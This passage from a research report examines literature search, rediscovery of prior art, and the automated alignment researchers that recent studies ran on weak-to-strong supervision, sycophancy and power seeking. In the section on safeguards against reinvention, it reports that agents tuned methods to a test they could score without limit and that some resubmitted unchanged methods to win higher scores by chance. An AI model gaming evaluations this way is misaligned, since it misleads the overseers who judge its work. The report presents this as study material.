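A search can also miss a relevant paper that is in the collection because the query and the paper describe the same thing in different words. This problem is called *vocabulary mismatch*, and relabeling an idea creates it. For example, if a newcomer to interpretability has read about superposition and wants to know what came before it, a good search would find the literature on disentanglement, including the 2012 work by Bengio and colleagues.

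A simple keyword search scores a document $d$ by adding up the rarity of every query word $t$ that it contains:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q \cap d} \ln \frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. In a hypothetical collection of a million papers, 2,000 contain "superposition", 250,000 contain "neural" and 400,000 contain "network". For the query "superposition neural network", a quantum physics paper that contains only "superposition" scores $\ln 500$, or about 6.2. A disentanglement paper that contains only the other two words scores $\ln 4 + \ln 2.5$, or about 2.3. All 2,000 papers that contain "superposition" will rank above it, and many of them will be about physics. The search could still find the 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues, but only because they happened to use the word "superposition".

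Embeddings may do better, depending on the query. Suppose an embedding gives each text three numbers that measure, in order, how much it is about concepts and neurons, separating the factors behind an image, and quantum physics. The newcomer could search for the word alone or describe the mechanism without naming it: "Single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. How can we find or train a representation with one unit for each concept?"

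| Query | Similarity to a disentanglement paper (2, 2, 0) | Similarity to a quantum physics paper (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **"Superposition"** (1, 0, 2) | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| **The mechanism, without its name** (3, 1, 0) | 0.89 | 0 |

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody assigns each one a meaning. A recent embedding model may also have learned the machine learning sense of "superposition", and then the bare word would work better than it does here. For a term coined last week, such as "dissent-gated oversight", the model has only the ordinary meanings of the words, so a description is much safer.

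Describing the mechanism also makes the researcher decide which part of the idea matters. The description above fits entanglement in general, but a query about the part specific to superposition, such as "storing many rarely active signals in fewer dimensions and recovering them", would point toward Thorpe's 1989 paper and dictionary learning. Each part is worth a separate search. After finding one relevant paper, the assistant can follow its references and the later papers that cite it, which mostly use the older vocabulary. The tools that Bragg and colleagues supplied can do this and can also search passages within papers, which helps when the precedent is a paragraph in a paper about something else.

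The assistant can also suggest what other fields call the idea, and for superposition it may well suggest disentanglement. But this case is easy because Casper and others have publicly compared the two, and a model may have learned the connection from them. If nobody has noticed that two ideas are the same, a model has no such comparison to learn from. Gupta and Pruthi's test with disguised copies, which OpenScholar and the other tools failed, was closer to that situation. The models they tested are old now, but the result is a reason to test current assistants on renamed ideas before trusting them to find these ideas.

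### Do researchers who use AI cite more widely?

If assistants broaden what researchers read, reference lists should change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from the wording of abstracts when each author started writing with AI, then compared the author's citations before and after with those of similar authors who showed no sign of using it. The adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were 0.379 years younger on average and were cited slightly less often.

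They also had records of 246 million visits to papers on arXiv. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Compared with people who arrived from Google, people who arrived from Bing then opened books 26.3% more often, and the papers they opened were somewhat newer and less cited. This evidence is stronger in one respect, because researchers did not choose when Microsoft released the chatbot. But it covers only what people opened, which they may not have read or used.

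Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI leads scientists to a more diverse body of knowledge. Their results count against the fear that assistants would recommend only famous papers, but they are much weaker evidence about rediscovery. None of the three measures tracks whether a citation crosses into another field, and citing references that are four and a half months younger doesn't help a researcher who needs a paper from 1989. Kusumegi and colleagues mention that AI might help outsiders understand a discipline's jargon, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

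The study could not show whether the citations were apt, either. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the team examined only citations it could confirm as real, and that co-author Mathijs de Vaan called studying AI's effect on citation quality an important next step. An author who padded a reference list with recent, obscure papers would produce much the same numbers as one who had read widely. The study also does not establish cause and effect. Researchers may turn to AI when they start on a new topic, and would then have cited different work anyway. The data end before multi-step search assistants became common.

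Reference lists were already growing. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the average number of references rose in all five disciplines they covered. Growth leveled off in computer science and physics but sped up in the health and life sciences. They suggest that biomedical researchers had begun using language models for literature reviews, but did not test this.

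Bekkerman and colleagues' figures for computer science are relevant to Chan's old proposal that every research post should have a related-work section. The share of papers with one rose from 32% to 66%, while the average section shrank from 1,955 to 1,267 words. Authors now seem to cite more works and discuss each one less. But some of the shrinkage may be a measurement artifact, because the study measured each section up to the next heading its software recognized, and the software recognized more headings as papers became more standardized.

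Science as a whole can also narrow while individual researchers read more widely. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that research using AI covered a narrower range of topics than other research, although most of that evidence predates language models.

### Does grounding make ideas more derivative?

An assistant that reads a few papers before proposing an idea may stay close to them. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, tested this in October with 45,000 AI-generated ideas on 15 machine learning topics, one of which combined alignment with fairness, safety and privacy. For each idea, a model received either the topic alone or the topic with the titles and abstracts of eight papers. Wang and colleagues chose the papers by five methods,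 including similarity to the topic, citation count, and links from one paper to the next.

Variety was measured as the average distance between the ideas' embeddings. Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated from the topic alone. But pooling ideas from ten different sets of papers gave 10.2 to 18.1% more variety than the topic alone for four of the five methods. The exception was the method that followed chains of citations, which kept leading to similar sets of papers.

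To see which papers had shaped an idea, they removed one paper at a time and had the model go through the finished text again. They divided each idea into its motivation, core idea, approach and plan for validation. The influence of paper $k$ on part $c$ is

$$A_{k,c} = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{j \in T_c} \mathrm{JS}\big(\pi_j,\ \pi_j^{-k}\big)$$

where $T_c$ is the set of positions in that part of the text, $\pi_j$ is the model's prediction for position $j$ with all eight papers, and $\pi_j^{-k}$ is its prediction without paper $k$. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two papers had the most influence on any of the four parts. In 39.5%, a single paper led all of them.

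Some of this influence had little to do with the papers' content. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the eight papers, the first one in the new order still received 21.7 to 34.5% of the total influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%.

Grounding therefore makes ideas more derivative in one sense, since each draws heavily on a paper or two. It is less clear that grounding makes them more likely to repeat earlier work. When a language model searched the web and rated the ideas' novelty, the ratings hardly varied with the method of choosing papers. But it rated only one idea for each combination of model, topic and method, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of three PhD students. Wang and colleagues also warn that such a search can miss relevant studies, and that ideas worded differently may share the same approach.

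The dependence on a few papers could even help researchers give credit. If an idea draws on one of eight supplied papers, a researcher can read all eight and cite the right one. There is no such list for an idea that a model recalls from training. But the influence scores track the model's predictions and do not establish where an idea came from. The papers in this experiment all dated from January to July 2026, so an idea that repeated a 2015 robotics paper would have looked as well grounded as any other.

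Varying the papers between attempts would make sense, as would searching again once there is an idea to describe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system with some of these features. Four "librarian" agents survey the literature before five automated alignment researchers start work, and each researcher does a fresh web search before choosing a method. But all five share one survey, which could draw them toward the same few papers.

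### Tools for the alignment literature

People have been building search tools for alignment since before ChatGPT. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected papers and forum posts into a dataset and used embeddings to sort the research into five clusters. They also trained a classifier that could detect relevant articles missing from the original dataset. Finding papers on a subject is easier than finding prior art, because two papers on the same subject can contain different ideas.

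Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee later used embeddings of a similar collection, the Alignment Research Dataset, to help ChatGPT answer questions with citations (*Introducing AlignmentSearch*). They reported much better answers than ChatGPT gave alone, but they judged the improvement only by reading the answers.

A more recent LessWrong post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers with summaries and tags. Its author, a former trader new to the field, started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it confidently classified as AI safety. The author found the database helpful for planning projects and locating obscure datasets, but advised readers not to place much trust in Claude's novelty scores.

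The way the author collected the papers limits the database's ability to detect rediscovery. Forgotten prior art from another field is unlikely to cite three AI safety papers, and anything from before 2020 is excluded. The author acknowledged that the database also underrepresented blog posts. When a commenter asked about Distill, the online journal where Olah and colleagues published their 2020 introduction to circuits, the author found that nothing from it was included. The author has since been working on adding forum posts. For now, the database is better suited to finding overlap within recent safety research than to finding what that research has borrowed from older work or other fields.

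Scry has the opposite design. *Show EA programmatic internet research scry.io* (2026), a September post by its developer, describes an index of a substantial fraction of the internet, with ten billion embeddings that AI agents can search by writing their own database queries. An index of that size could hold both the alignment post and the robotics paper. The post reports no evaluation, so it is unclear whether an agent would connect them.

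None of these projects reports a test of whether it prevents duplicated work. A basic test would not be hard to run. Someone would collect pairs of papers in which the later one repeats the earlier, describe the later method in neutral words, and hide everything published after the later paper. The tool would pass if the earlier paper appeared among its first ten results. Bragg and colleagues' search tools can already exclude papers by date. The pairs would have to be newly found, because a model may have read about causal scrubbing and the interchange intervention, which would make the test too easy. A second test could check whether the tool changes what researchers do. Half of a group would use it from the start of their projects, and experts would later count how often each half had repeated earlier work without credit.

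## What automated alignment researchers propose

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of that kind. The most direct evidence from safety research comes from two 2026 studies by researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic. In each, teams of automated alignment researchers (AARs) worked for days on a safety problem. Neither study measured rediscovery, but both tracked how varied the agents' ideas were, and the later one required every agent to cite earlier work.

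### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a small version of this problem. A weak language model labels some examples, a stronger model trains on the labels, and the researcher looks for a way to make the student better than its teacher. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The score is the "performance gap recovered",

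$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test.

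The methods in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) transferred unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also adapted one of the top methods, "EM Posterior", to Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's production training system, where it gained half a point, within the noise. They tried only this method, and they suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too crudely. The 0.97 result is therefore good evidence that agents can search a well-defined problem, but not that the methods they found are useful elsewhere.

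### Nine agents, a few ideas

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. When agents had no assigned starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still nearly tripled the human score but made much less progress than the agents with assigned starting points.

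To measure the difference, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. If a share $p_k$ of the agents is working on family $k$ at a given moment, the *entropy* of the team is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Nine agents working on nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. The entropy is 0.92 bits if six work on self-training and three on combining several models, and zero if all nine work on the same family. The entropy of the undirected team collapsed quickly, and assigning directions prevented this.

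Entropy measures how much the agents' proposals differ from one another, not how much they differ from earlier work. Nine agents could spread across nine families and each copy a published paper. The collapse is still a reason not to treat agreement between agents as confirmation, because the agents share a model and its training and so are not independent discoverers in Merton's sense.

Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance did not solve the problem, because the pool was also heavily skewed toward self-training. How much sharing results helped depended on how the agents could search them. Even nine agents on one project can miss one another's work when they have to guess the right query. In preliminary runs, a keyword search of the team's findings worked less well than copying all of them into each agent's workspace, where an agent could come across results it would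 not have known to look for.

### Safeguards against reinvention

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) describes the system with four "librarian" agents. The system worked on ten problems, including power seeking and *sycophancy*, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model in about half an hour. Each method's score was how much it closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result, averaged over several benchmarks in a way that rewards improvement on all of them.

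Four librarians first wrote a shared survey so that the researchers would "build on existing work rather than reinvent it". One covered general safety training, one the particular problem, one how the problem arises and is measured, and one recent related work. Each entry describes a method's central idea, its training objective, when it should help, and the settings needed to reproduce it. The researchers could search the web and add entries at any point, and one working on sycophancy added an entry on how models lose general skills during further training. So the survey could reach beyond safety research, but none of the four assignments would lead a librarian directly to a statistics paper from 1979.

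The researchers also posted every result and its code to a shared forum, where the others could extend the code instead of writing it again. Some repetition remained. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Before training anything, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" on its method, with a related-work section citing at least five works. It could not revise the paper after seeing the results. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected it if the two differed in any important way. Chen and colleagues describe no similar check on whether the references were accurate or whether the agent had left out a closer precedent.

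To see which parts of the system mattered, they repeated the sycophancy search with some of them missing:

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| **Survey, forum and internet** | 23.3% |
| **Survey and internet, no forum** | 17.1% |
| **Forum only** | 20.7% |
| **Forum and a survey written beforehand, no internet** | 29.4% |

The forum appears to add about six points and the survey nearly nine, but each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues found larger differences when they repeated the same setup. Removing internet access also appears to add six points, as much as the forum. These scores measure how well the agents reduced sycophancy, so they don't show whether agents without the survey or the forum reinvented more.

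### What 1,601 methods had in common

The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten problems, and on most problems one type of training dominated. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that Chen and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others. On power seeking, 95% used *preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Most of these used a 2023 version called direct preference optimization (DPO). Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to "the dominant literature", and Anthropic reported that the agents mostly converged on methods that researchers already favored.

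The 98% figure counts methods of one type, not copies of one paper. The link to Wei's paper is also loose, since an agent working on deception cited that paper for its templated prompts and listed training on the model's own answers as a difference from it. In the main sycophancy run, about three-quarters of the methods also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The agents typically steered the model away from sycophancy while it wrote the answers it would later train on, as the winning method did. So nearly all the agents started from the same type of method, but the percentage doesn't measure how many of them ended up with something already published.

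Practical limits also led the agents to converge on similar methods. Only two of the 1,601 relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because half an hour on one processor is too short for it. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, however, the agents began with ordinary training on example answers and switched to preference optimization when it worked better.

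Human researchers also converged on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

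Both mini-papers cite the same precedent for this core. The agent gives the paper's title as "Behavioural Consistency Training" and its year as 2025, but the identification number it gives belongs to a paper from March 2024. A reader who looks up the number will still find the right work.

Starting agents from different human ideas made their methods more varied only briefly. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams whose five agents each started from a different human idea with teams that shared one idea and teams that had none, with seven runs of each. Teams with five ideas had an early entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods from one family and one from another.

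The vague directions in the April study had worked much better. The tasks differed, so it is hard to say why. One possible reason is that the August agents could abandon their starting idea after giving it a fair try, and had a common survey to fall back on.

### Filtering for novelty

Chen and colleagues also tried to force the agents away from familiar methods. They defined two scores from 1 to 100, which AI judges assign after searching the web:

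| Score | Dissimilarity: how far is the method from existing work? | Surprise: would a researcher predictably think of it? |
|---|---|---|
| **1–20** | Essentially the same as a published technique | The field's default method, unchanged |
| **21–40** | A close variant | An obvious combination of standard techniques |
| **41–60** | Recognizably related, with a substantial new part or combination | A sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious |
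| **61–80** | Substantially different from the nearest work | A combination most researchers would not try, or a new component |
| **81–100** | Nothing close in the literature | A training signal that a literature search does not turn up |

The judges must name the papers they compare a method with, and must look for work that undercuts its originality before giving it a high score. They rate only the core mechanism, not how complicated the method is or whether it works. The human researchers' 30 ideas were not especially original by these standards either, with an average dissimilarity score of 45, near the bottom of the middle band.

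In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a method only if a judge scored it above 60 for surprise. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively, but this comparison is limited because the researchers had proposed only one idea for power seeking.

The share of the performance gap closed rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy but stayed at 41% on power seeking. Chen and colleagues then audited the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations that might provoke bad behavior and another grades the result. The novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking. On sycophancy it did worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model, even though its benchmark score had gone up.

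The surprise score rose partly because the agents could not train any method that scored too low on it. They could also resubmit without limit, which gave a noisy judge many chances to pass a method by mistake. If a judge's scores for a method average 50, with a standard deviation of 8 across different wordings, a single submission has about an 11% chance of scoring above 60, but ten submissions have a 67% chance of getting at least one score that high. Dissimilarity also rose, from 47 to 57 on sycophancy and from 47 to 69 on power seeking. The agents did not have to reach a minimum dissimilarity score, so some of that change is probably real.

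A method can get a high surprise score even if it has prior art. The score is based on whether a researcher would predictably think of the method, and a forgotten technique from another field could surprise everyone. The dissimilarity score comes closer to measuring whether the method is new, but it depends on whether the judge's search finds the earlier work. Neither score accounts for whether earlier work is credited.

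### Credited reuse and "overlap density"

A method can score very low on both scales and be credited reuse rather than repackaging. For example, one of the August mini-papers proposes using DPO against sycophancy. It cites the paper that introduced DPO and says its own contribution is building the pairs of answers from the model's responses to a user who pushes back. Nobody has checked how many of the 1,601 mini-papers credit earlier work in this way, but if most do, the convergence in the August study comes mainly from agents building on known work and saying so.

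In the April study, Wen and colleagues thought that most of the agents' ideas were intuitive but that a few were "alien", such as a method called "Overlap Density". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already introduced a quantity called overlap density for the same problem. The paper focuses on training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only a stronger model can learn. The weak model labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the strong model can then learn the hard pattern from them. Shin and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding such examples and used it to choose training data.

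The agent's method also selects training data for a strong student. It scores each example on four signals, such as whether similar examples have the same label and whether the teacher's uncertainty was moderate, then trains on the top half. That recipe may well be new, but the name and purpose are not. Wen and colleagues do not mention the 2024 paper in their description of the method. The agent could have learned the term in training or found it in a search. Either way, a reader who accepted the description "alien" would credit the agent with a concept that three people had published more than a year earlier.

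### EM Posterior and the noisy-label literature

EM Posterior, the method that failed to transfer to production, has precedents that go back further. Wen and colleagues do not compare it with earlier work, so the following comparison is this report's own.

The method assumes that the weak teacher's labels are unreliable. It first has the untrained strong model pick the better reply, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's picks to get a probability that each label is correct. The student trains on these probabilities. Finally, the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeats the cycle once more.

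The "EM" in the agent's method is the expectation–maximization algorithm. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used it to estimate how often the people who compile a patient's record make mistakes when nobody knows the true answer. The algorithm guesses the true answers, uses them to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

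Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added a classifier that learns at the same time. Their example was radiologists who disagree about whether a spot on a scan is cancer. Let $p$ be the classifier's probability that the answer is yes, $\alpha$ the chance that a radiologist says yes when the truth is yes, and $\beta$ the chance that the radiologist says no when the truth is no. If one radiologist says yes, the probability that this is right becomes

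$$\mu = \frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)(1-\beta)}$$

EM Posterior uses the same formula, with the teacher as the radiologist and the strong model's probability as $p$. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 30% chance of being better and the teacher picks A. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.95, the probability rises to 89%. If both are 0.5, the teacher is only guessing, so the probability stays at 30%.

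Raykar and colleagues assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every scan, but conceded that this is not entirely true. In *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010), Yan, Rosales and colleagues let a labeler's reliability vary with the example, as the agent's method does.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) is the closest match to EM Posterior. When each example has only one label, Dawid and Skene's procedure fails because it estimates that every labeler is perfect. The same problem arises with a single weak teacher. Khetan and colleagues solved it by comparing the labels with the predictions of the model being trained, as EM Posterior does in its later rounds.

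| Part of EM Posterior | Closest of the four earlier works | What EM Posterior changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate the labeler's errors without correct answers** | Dawid and Skene | The labeler is a language model |
| **Combine the label with a model's prediction by Bayes' rule** | Raykar and colleagues | The first prediction comes from an untrained language model |
| **Let the error rates depend on the example** | Yan and colleagues | They depend on how confident and consistent the two models are |
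| **Train on the probabilities, re-estimate the errors, repeat** | Khetan and colleagues | Very little |
| **Question the strong model with several prompts, in both orders** | None | Possibly new, though work on prompting may contain it |

The statistical core is old, but the way of questioning the language model may be new. Wen and colleagues name none of the four papers in their description, so by the definition used here, the core as presented in the post is unacknowledged repackaging. The agent may have named its sources in its logs, though, and few people would expect a full bibliography in a short blog summary. Anyone who knows the EM algorithm can also recognize the method's origin from its name, whereas the name "semantic resonance" did not reveal the connection to Lin's uncertainty graph.

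The human-written papers show what the missing credit would look like. Khetan and colleagues trace their model to Dawid and Skene, then explain how it differs from each of the nearest alternatives. They also complain that research on crowdsourced labels and research on training classifiers tend "to proceed in isolation". Casper made a similar complaint about interpretability six years later.

Khetan and colleagues' 2017 paper gives conditions for their procedure to work, including a labeler whose quality is above a threshold and a model that is robust to wrong labels. In the production test, the strong model's predictions were too weak to correct the labels. Someone who had read the paper might have checked for this sort of problem before running the test.

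### Efficient reuse or a narrow search

The agents' reliance on published methods was arguably good engineering. Their task was to reduce sycophancy or deception, not to be original, and with half an hour of training per method, it made sense to start from something that works. Agents given a human idea to start from did no better or worse than agents without one, in a comparison of 30 runs each. Teams that explored more widely did not do better across the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems where researchers had proposed ideas. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

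The other reading is that the agents stopped searching where the dominant literature stops. Assigned directions led to much better results in April, so the undirected agents had settled too early. The novelty filter led to a safer method for power seeking that the agents had not found when free to choose. These results suggest that good methods exist outside the agents' usual range, but they come from a handful of runs, and the filter's failure on sycophancy is evidence against this.

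I find the first reading more convincing for the task the agents had, and the second more worrying for anyone who hopes agents will discover what people have missed. Reuse is efficient only if someone knows what is being reused. The August agents could search the web at any point, including beyond the safety literature. But outside the novelty experiment, Chen and colleagues describe no separate search for precedents once an agent had finished its mini-paper. Such a search would work best with a neutral description of the mechanism. For EM Posterior, a query such as "learning from one unreliable labeler" might well lead to Khetan or to Dawid and Skene.

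## Whether software can tell that an idea is new

Many AI research systems already include a novelty check, so an automated alignment researcher could search for earlier versions of its idea before anyone reads its mini-paper. A check has to find the earlier papers closest to the idea, then decide whether any of them contains it. Published tests mostly measure the second step, because the testers supply the right papers.

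A check can fail by passing an old idea or by rejecting a new one. The *false alarm rate* is the share of new ideas that a check rejects. It matters as much as the catch rate, the share of old ideas rejected, because a check that rejects everything catches every old idea but also rejects every new one.

### Four designs

The simplest design scores how similar an idea's text is to earlier papers. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rate novelty from 0 to 5. It retrieves related papers, measures their similarity to the idea, and turns the result into a score $s_{\text{sim}}$ that is high when the similarity is low. A language model gives its own estimate $s_0$, and the final score is $0.7\,s_{\text{sim}} + 0.3\,s_0$. But text similarity is a weak test of whether two ideas are the same, because papers on one subject can propose different methods and a renamed idea may look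 quite unlike its source.

Training on good examples can make similarity more useful. *NoveltyRank* (Yan, Li and Feng, 2025) trained small models on papers' titles, abstracts and similarity to earlier work. Given a paper accepted at a leading conference and a random preprint, the best model picked the accepted paper as more novel 75% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.1 without extra training. But acceptance is a poor measure of novelty, because reviewers also accept papers for being thorough or useful.

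In other checks, a language model reads the retrieved papers and decides whether the idea is new. The AI Scientist's model writes a query, looks at up to ten results, and either decides or searches again, for at most ten rounds. If it never decides, the system treats the idea as old. CoI-Agent, another system that generates research ideas, has the more worrying default of treating an idea as new when its search returns nothing, which is the mistake Mossel warned about.

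The Idea Novelty Checker, described in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), compares ideas by four facets: purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. It collects candidate papers through keyword searches and a search for similar passages, then keeps the 100 whose embeddings are closest to the idea's. A language model ranks these papers by the facets they share with the idea. GPT-4o then compares the idea with the top ten, guided by 15 examples that experts labeled.

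On 58 ideas that were not new, the full system, which ranks papers by facets, was right 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to 14% when the model ranked papers by general relevance instead. About eight of the top ten papers stayed the same, so one or two papers can apparently change a verdict. This test contained no new ideas, so it can't measure the false alarm rate. On a mixed set of 32 ideas, the checker's verdicts matched the experts' 81% of the time, and those from a prompt in Si and colleagues' system matched 78% of the time, a difference of one idea. The same people had labeled both the examples and the test ideas, which probably helped the checker.

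The checker also defines novelty generously. It counts an idea as new if the idea differs from every retrieved paper in one core facet or applies known facets in a new field. Dissent-gated oversight is new by that rule because the 2015 paper on committee stopping was about robots. The definition is reasonable, but a check that uses it would pass much of the borrowing that alignment's critics complain about, whether or not it is credited.

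Comparing the parts of an idea separately does not guarantee better scores. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a system that does this for problem, method and findings. The system's scores had a correlation of 0.384 with experts' ratings of 93 ideas, compared with 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini's scores.

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares papers claim by claim. A language model extracts a paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions, then writes three differently worded queries for each. The model has to describe the task in the field's general terms and leave out any names the paper introduces, which should help the search find similar work described in different words. For one paper on training AI agents, the queries returned 2,328 results, and filters cut these to 73. The model then compares each contribution with the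 full text of the closest papers and quotes the passages it relies on. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on more than 500 conference submissions, and their preliminary analysis suggests that it can find closely related papers that authors overlooked.

### How ClaimNov scores an idea

The most thorough audit of these checks is Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, published in October. They also built a claim-by-claim check of their own, ClaimNov, which has five stages:

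1. A small language model extracts the idea's claims, usually two or three, and sorts them into problems, methods, resources and results. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the reference pool.
2. For each claim, software uses embeddings to find the closest claims of the same type, taking at most one from each paper.
3. The small model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for complete coverage.
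4. Software combines the ratings into a novelty score for each claim and for the whole idea.
5. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, their matches, the ratings and the abstracts. It decides whether any single paper already does substantially what the idea proposes, and names that paper.

In the fourth stage, each rating $\ell$ becomes a number $e = (\ell-1)/4$ between 0 and 1. The software sorts these from highest to lowest and takes an average in which each match counts half as much as the one before:

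$$a(c) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha^{i-1} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha^{i-1}}, \qquad \nu(c) = 1 - a(c), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Here $a(c)$ is how well earlier work covers claim $c$, and $\nu(c)$ is the claim's novelty. Suppose the halting rule in dissent-gated oversight has three matches, rated 5, 3 and 2. These become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so coverage is

$$\frac{1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{1.3125}{1.75} = 0.75$$

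and the claim's novelty is 0.25.

This average can understate how well forgotten work covers a claim. If the committee stopping paper covers the claim completely but the other nine matches are unrelated alignment papers rated 1, coverage is only about 0.5, even though the pool contains the exact idea. A precedent from another field will often look like this, with one strong match and nothing similar around it.

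For the whole idea, the software averages the claims' coverage with weights $w_c$ that depend on their type:

$$N = 1 - \frac{\sum_c w_c\, a(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Problems have a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, methods 0.2 and resources 0.1. If the halting rule is a method with a coverage of 0.75, and the proposal's only other claim is an experimental result with a coverage of 0.2, then $N$ = 1 − (0.15 + 0.06)/0.5 = 0.58. A proposal with a mostly old method and a mostly new result therefore scores as more new than old. The final judge can overrule this score because it reads the matches themselves.

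### 1,060 test proposals

Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov and seven existing checks on four sets of proposals:

| Set | Proposals | How they made it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disguised papers** | 400 | Rewrote each of 100 recent conference papers as four new-looking proposals | Reject |
| **Later-realized ideas** | 400 | Had Claude generate ideas from older papers, then kept those with a contribution that appeared only in later papers | Pass |
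| **Disputed claims** | 160 | Took papers in which a reviewer had said that earlier work already contained a contribution | Name the earlier work, usually without rejecting the paper |
| **Hybrids** | 100 | Added one published contribution to a later-realized idea | Pass, and name the source of the addition |

The disguised papers all appeared after March 2026, too late for the judging models to have seen them in training. The four levels of disguise are easiest to see on the committee stopping paper:

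| Level | What changes | Committee stopping in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | "We did" becomes "we propose" | "We will train five controllers and halt the robot when they disagree" |
| **2** | All the wording | "Several policies with different random seeds will run together, and the machine will wait for an operator when their choices differ" |
| **3** | The motivation and order, and the method loses its name | A proposal to save on human labeling, in which a robot asks only about actions its controllers dispute |
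| **4** | The starting point and emphasis, and specific numbers disappear | A proposal that begins with how juries reach verdicts and arrives at the halting rule near the end |

A language model confirmed that the core contribution survived levels 3 and 4. After dropping five papers that had no usable pool, Liu and colleagues had 380 disguised proposals. They ran every check twice on each one, first with the original paper in the pool and then without it. A good check should reject the proposal the first time and pass it the second, when nothing left in the pool contains the idea.

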